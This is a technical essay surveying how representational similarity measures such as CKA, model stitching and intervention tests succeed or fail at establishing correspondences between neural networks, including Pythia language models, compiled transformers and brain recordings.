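Some differences between representations reflect a choice that the task leaves open. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give the example of four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and a linear readout recovers the stimulus perfectly however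 the whole set is rotated.

Suppose four stimuli lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. With an offset of 0, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the inner product of any two different stimuli is 0. With an offset of 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons equally, and the inner product of neighboring stimuli is 0.5. Linear CKA between the two representations is 0.82. They also differ under linear regression, since the second explains only two thirds of the variance in the first.

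Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that codes can support the same performance with different representations. If a task treats all rotations of the stimuli alike, rotating the stimuli before they are encoded cannot affect the best achievable performance. The inner products between activations stay the same only if this also rotates the activation space, which it usually doesn't for nonlinear codes. This is the reverse of the mimic effect, in which networks with different functions look alike.

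More neurons can reduce the effect. The normalized inner product of two stimuli 90 degrees apart varies with the offset by 0.50 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. But training can bring the effect back. With noisy training, 15 neurons collapsed into four directions, and a penalty on activity left only four active. The representation also kept drifting under weight decay, so small weights were not enough to determine a single representation.

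That is consistent with the uniqueness result of Theiss and colleagues, which excludes cases like the four-neuron code. In that code, the nonlinear parts of opposite neurons cancel in the output, so the function doesn't determine which nonlinear features the network uses.

The effect also appeared in 1,000 small networks trained to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. CKA between networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Among networks with 15 active neurons, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to the offset. Inner products in three pretrained vision models also changed with an image's rotation, but the models' tasks may not treat all rotations alike, so this doesn't show that the differences are irrelevant.

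### What ordinary training selects

The reliability of CKA on real models depends on which solution training reaches. In a linear network, gradient descent with very small steps leaves the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ unchanged. For a hidden direction with a strength of 1 in both layers, this difference is 0. Multiplying the first layer's strength by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 changes it to about −100. Training from small weights starts with a difference near 0, so it cannot reach the scaled version. Weight decay shrinks the difference over time, even if the initial weights were large. Small initial weights and weight decay therefore both favor solutions with a unique representation.

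Noise from training on small batches has a similar effect. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) models this noise as a penalty on the size of the gradients. It proves that the penalty makes deep linear networks of any width and depth learn the same representation up to rotation and scale, even if one network's inputs are an invertible transformation of the other's. Most solutions that fit the data perfectly don't share a representation in this way. The match disappears if the step size is effectively zero, if the labels are transformed, or if training becomes unstable before reaching the shared solution.

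*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), the source of the original theorem, states that weight decay also breaks this agreement. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that the smallest weights give a unique representation, because that representation depends on the inputs. Weight decay should therefore make representations more similar across copies trained on the same data, but less similar across networks that receive the same information in different forms, such as images and captions.

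The theorem about batch noise also predicts more agreement than was observed. In its model, every hidden layer matches every other, even within one network, so CKA could not distinguish layers. CKA did distinguish them in the 2019 layer-matching test, so those networks did not reach the state that the theorem describes, and something else must explain their agreement.

The massive activations in some language models and the block structure in large image classifiers suggest that trained models can also be far from balanced. For such models, a low CKA may be caused by a few dominant directions rather than a difference in function.

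Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity before they compute a score. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they can rescale each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length, without changing the network's output. In the example with 100 neurons, this would raise CKA from 0.20 back to 1 if the weights were originally balanced. Rescaling would not remove duplicated neurons or the effect of a stimulus symmetry.

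## Testing correspondences inside language models

Researchers who find high CKA between two language models often want to apply a finding about one to the other. For example, they may have found a direction that marks toxic text in a small model and want the matching direction in a larger one. To do this, they need a correspondence, a map from activations in one model to their counterparts in the other. CKA doesn't provide this map. Even after debiasing or calibration, a high score means only that the two models arrange the chosen inputs similarly along their high-variance directions.

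The score also does not distinguish between models that are similar because both track grammar and models that are similar because both respond to the same individual words. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) therefore compares models by which linguistic features shape their representations. Models from the same family tended to organize linguistic information similarly, but the results did not support the idea that scale alone makes all models converge.

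### False maps with an unchanged score

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) directly tests whether CKA can validate a map between layers. The researchers used three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and chose four pairs of layers, each from two different models. They ran the models on 240 passages of 128 tokens. They fitted a linear map W from one layer's activations to the other's on half of the passages, using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They scored the map on the other half and accepted it if either the share of variance it explained (R²) or linear CKA exceeded 0.5.

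For each pair of layers, they also built five maps that should fail. The table gives medians over the four pairs. The output correlation comes from an intervention test explained below.

| Map | Held-out R² | CKA | Output correlation | Accepted by R² or CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map under test | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| Fitted to shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 3 of 4 |
| Map under test, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 3 of 4 |
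| Fitted to random data with the target's covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 3 of 4 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 3 of 4 |
| Fitted to an untrained target model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |

The rule accepted 12 of the 20 false maps. The clearest example is the rotated map, whose predictions are about as large as the true activations but unrelated to them. Its squared error is therefore nearly twice the variance, and R² is close to 1 − 2 = −1. CKA doesn't change, because its formula contains only the two sets of activations, X and Y, and not the map W. Computing CKA between XW and Y instead wouldn't detect the rotation either, because rotations don't change linear CKA.

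The figure of 12 in 20 doesn't estimate the error rate for other models. Four of the five kinds of false map leave X and Y unchanged, so CKA has the same value for them as for the map under test. That value exceeded 0.5 for three pairs of layers, which accounts for all 12 acceptances. For the remaining pair, layer 2 of the 70-million-parameter model and layer 4 of the 160-million-parameter one, CKA was too low for any false map to be accepted, but the good map would have been rejected too.

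Held-out R² did much better. On its own, it would have accepted only two false maps, both fitted on disjoint text. These maps may have fit well because of an outlier activation at a fixed token position, which a map can predict regardless of the text. Testing on held-out text also matters, because R² accepted 80 per cent of the false maps when the researchers fitted and scored them on the same eight inputs.

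### Carrying a perturbation across

The researchers then tested whether each map carried functional effects from one model to the other.

1. Choose a token position in a text and add a small set of changes to model A's activations there. The changes come from a second text, the donor.
2. Multiply the same changes by W and add the result to model B's activations at that position.
3. Record how the next-token predictions of each model shift.
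4. Repeat with other donors, subtract each model's average shift, and correlate what remains between the two models.

A map passed if the median correlation exceeded 0.2. With 480 interventions per pair of layers, the map under test passed in all four cases and every false map failed. As a further control, the researchers kept the map under test but mismatched the donors, and the correlation fell to −0.09. The correlation therefore depended on the particular change, not just on both models having been disturbed.

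Subtracting the average removes any response that all donors produce, since such a response can be misleading. An earlier version of the test overwrote the activations at every position with one averaged donor vector, which pushed both models toward the same common words. A control made from random tokens then scored 0.70, compared with 0.39 for the genuine pair. Changing one position at a time removed most of this problem even before the subtraction.

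The same procedure worked on ESM-2, a family of language models trained on protein sequences. The R²-or-CKA rule accepted 12 of 15 false maps, while the intervention test rejected all 15. The maps under test explained a median of 47 per cent of the held-out variance, yet their output shifts correlated almost perfectly, so a map can evidently miss about half of the variance and still carry the part that affects the output.

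These results are strong evidence against using CKA to certify a map, but the positive cases are less certain than the negative ones because nobody has independently established that layer 4 of one Pythia model corresponds to layer 8 of another. The ESM-2 experiment had better positive controls. It compared a layer with itself and with its neighbor in the same model, and the test accepted both. Passing the test also doesn't show that two models reach their predictions by the same steps. Both Pythia models predict the next token, so a map that preserves the information relevant to that task could pass even if the models computed it differently.

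The test also requires models with comparable outputs. The Pythia models share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, so their predictions cover the same list of tokens. The researchers earlier tried a chemistry model as a control, but it shared no vocabulary with an English model, so the correlation was undefined. Comparing Pythia with a model that divides text differently would require a common set of outputs, such as answers to multiple-choice questions.

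### Interventions on features

Researchers can also use interventions to check individual features, which matters if they follow the earlier advice to compare models by sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes such a check on four layers of Pythia models. The researchers matched each feature with the next token it favored most, and required that token to be more than four times as common as usual when the feature was active. All 16 artificial features failed.

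They then took the 150 strongest features from each layer and subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activations. A feature passed if this hurt predictions of its associated token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could evaluate, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features with similar activity. A feature's association with a token therefore helped to predict its effect, but more than half of the features did not have the predicted effect.

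Some of those failures may have occurred because the test was insensitive. The researchers also removed directions chosen because they should affect a given token. In the 410-million-parameter model, this often hurt predictions of other tokens more than predictions of the given one. In the 160-million-parameter model, the test detected 90 per cent of the chosen directions but supported only 40 per cent of the features, so insensitivity can't explain most of the failures there. When the researchers instead added features where they were normally inactive, the results supported 65 per cent of the 405. Claims that features match across models should therefore specify whether they concern removing the features, adding them or both.

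Similarity measures are poor substitutes for such experiments. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* reports a test in which researchers removed parts of networks and measured the consequences. All the similarity measures responded more to changes in what a linear classifier could decode than to changes in the network's own performance.

Interventions can mislead too, because they may create activations that the network never produces. Bleher (2026) warns in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that setting neurons to zero has this effect. Bleher's alternative is to change the input gradually until the chosen neurons become inactive, so that every intermediate state is one the network can produce. This is practical for the tiny networks in that study but harder for a language model, whose inputs are discrete tokens.

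### Joining two networks

Model stitching is an older way to test whether one network can use another's representation. Suppose f and g are two trained networks. The experimenter takes the layers of f up to layer i and the layers of g after layer j, and connects them with a small stitching layer T. For an input x, the combined network computes

g₍after j₎(T(f₍up to i₎(x))).

The experimenter keeps both halves fixed and trains only T, usually a linear map plus a constant. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as g, the representation from f contains the information the rest of g needs, in a form that T can convert.

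*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that two copies of an image classifier trained from different seeds could be joined at any layer with almost no loss. Brown and colleagues later applied stitching to language models alongside CKA. But successful stitching is weak evidence that two layers correspond. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports high accuracy even after joining layers from very different depths, especially when a later layer's output was fed into an earlier one. One explanation is that a later layer has discarded much of the image but kept its class, which is all the combined network needs.

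In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this on ten copies each of ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. They trained T in two ways. Task training adjusts T so that the combined network classifies correctly. Direct matching fits T only to reproduce g's own activations at layer j, much as the Pythia experiment fitted W. They then used each method to find the layer most similar to a given layer, first within the same network, where the right answer is the layer itself, and then in another copy.

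| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other copy, ResNet | Other copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task training | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by fit | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
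| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task training, another layer often scored as more similar to a given layer than the layer itself did, even though T started from the direct-matching solution. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to T learning to produce activations outside g's normal range because they happen to yield the right answers. CKA again did best at finding corresponding layers, but it found only about a third of them in the transformer, so its success on convolutional networks does not reliably predict how well it works on transformers.

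Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found still more extreme failures. They successfully stitched models trained on different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. Noise can work without containing any information about the original images. If it forms one cluster per class, T only has to send each cluster to a point that the rest of the classifier assigns to that class.

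*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes such failures to ordinary stitching not testing which input changes each model ignores. For example, a classifier that relies on color and one that relies on shape may both predict the right class, but changing an image's color would affect only the first. The paper proposes requiring compatibility in both directions. The Pythia intervention test avoids part of the problem by fitting W without using the models' predictions, then checking whether particular changes have matching effects, so a map can't pass merely by learning to produce correct answers.

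### Transformers compiled from programs

All these tests on trained models lack an independent account of what the models compute. Researchers can get one by building the computation themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in a language called RASP. Its operations on single tokens become feed-forward layers, and its operations that combine information from several positions become attention.

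One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled model, a feed-forward layer marks whether each letter is an x, and an attention layer then averages these marks over the earlier positions. The compiler gives each variable its own perpendicular directions in the residual stream, so an experimenter knows exactly where each variable is and when it appears. This model needs 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input.

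No published study appears to have tested CKA on compiled transformers, but the expected score is easy to calculate. Suppose two models encode four equally common letters and five equally common positions identically, using one neuron per letter and one per position. Each model also has one output variable with a variance of 0.1, which is uncorrelated with the input neurons and with the other model's output.

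1. Centering leaves the letters with three components of variance 1/4. Their squared variances sum to 3/16, or 0.1875.
2. The positions have four components of variance 1/5, whose squares sum to 4/25, or 0.16.
3. The output adds 0.1² = 0.01 to each model's total but nothing to the overlap between them.
4. Linear CKA is (0.1875 + 0.16) / (0.1875 + 0.16 + 0.01), or 0.97.

CKA between the outputs alone would be 0. A high score between the full residual streams would show only that both models still carry the input, so a useful test would also compare the variables each layer adds.

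Compiled models are also unusual because they have no layer normalization, a standard component that rescales activations, and their features don't share neurons. Lindner and colleagues partly address the second difference by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which can put features into superposition. An experimenter could therefore test how CKA changes as a model running a known program is compressed further. However, the compressed model does not always follow the original program step by step, so the experimenter would have to check that it does.

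Gupta and colleagues released the InterpBench benchmark in 2024. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) explains that they start with a compiled transformer and train a new one to preserve its computation and its circuit, the set of components that carries out the computation. The new weights look more like those of an ordinary trained model than the compiled weights do. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs and kept the 8 that passed their check. They note that these artificial transformers are useful because there is no established way to find a unique or provably correct circuit for a real one.

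### A similarity test with known programs

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) comes closest to the missing test, but it uses linear prediction instead of CKA. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They then used the InterpBench method to produce 100 transformers per program, with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate, so one could not tell from accuracy which program a model followed.

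Sun and Toneva compared two models by checking how often each was closer to another implementation of its own program than to the other model. The score is 0 if the implementation of its own program is always closer, and 1 if it is closer half the time, as expected if the two programs are the same. Pairs with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01.

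This is good evidence that representations can reveal the program when researchers have many implementations to compare. But training aligned all 100 implementations with the same compiled model, so they are not independent solutions. Ordinary networks that learned the same program might differ more from one another.

Sun and Toneva also tested pretrained models on sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should predict "Mary". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models within a family share a tokenizer and much of their design and training, so differences in these could also have contributed to the low score between families.

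### CKA and predictions in small language models

*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests CKA on two-layer transformers trained to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types. After "[]([]", the only correct closing bracket is ")". A known solution uses the first layer to calculate how deeply the brackets are nested and the second to find the most recent bracket still open. The solutions the models learned largely resembled this one.

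Friedman and colleagues trained three copies of a model at each of five widths, from 16 to 256, and compared copies of the same width. They applied CKA to the vectors that determine where the second attention layer attends, because these are central to the solution. CKA rose with width. But on bracket sequences nested more deeply than those in training, copies of the wider models made the same predictions less often, which is the opposite of what a researcher relying on CKA would have expected.

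The wider models might have seemed more alike partly because they pack their features less tightly. The choice of component also mattered, because CKA between the outputs of the second feed-forward layer followed prediction agreement more closely during training. That layer may therefore explain more of the disagreement. Friedman and colleagues chose a misleading component even though they knew the approximate solution in advance.

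Such surprises are less likely in networks with only a few hand-set neurons. Bleher built two that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. One has a separate neuron for each sign of each coordinate, while the other has to mix the coordinates in three neurons. Even in these networks, what counts as a feature depends partly on the experimenter's choice. A neuron that responds to positive x represents one feature if the experimenter treats x and y as the features, but a mixture if the experimenter uses rotated axes instead.

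Bleher also shows why tests on networks with known structure need untrained controls. The method finds groups of neurons that affect one another, and it recovered the designed pathways. It found larger groups in trained networks than in hand-built ones, but networks with random weights produced groups of comparable size, so larger groups do not by themselves show that training created more complex structure. For one of the two designs, five of twelve untrained results were larger than the trained result for the same quadrant.

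### Brains and artificial networks

Many of these checks are impossible on a brain. Brain recordings capture a small and noisy part of the activity, and researchers must also decide when to measure it. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019) compared several language models with recordings of people reading, averaging the scores over people and blocks of text and repeating the analysis at several delays after each word. Giving some models more context lowered their similarity to the brain recordings, even though more context usually helps language models understand text. The models may have become less brain-like, or the recordings may have missed the information that the extra context added.

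Experimenters can read every activation at a given layer of an artificial network, without measurement noise or an unknown delay, so poor measurement can't explain a low similarity score. They can run the same input again and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. They can also retrain the network, randomize its weights or change one activation and measure the exact effect on the output.

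Researchers with access to a model's internals still have to decide which inputs to use, how to weight the components, and whether two different representations serve the same function. When Han and colleagues applied regression to noise-free responses from known networks, they still sometimes identified the wrong architecture. Two language models may also divide the same sentence into different tokens, so researchers have to align words or average over whole texts before the rows of their activation matrices describe the same inputs. That choice can change how outlier channels affect the score.

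The microprocessor experiment showed that even complete access and exact interventions don't guarantee an explanation. The Pythia test was more informative because the proposed map predicted how each change in one model would affect the other, and a false map gave the wrong prediction.
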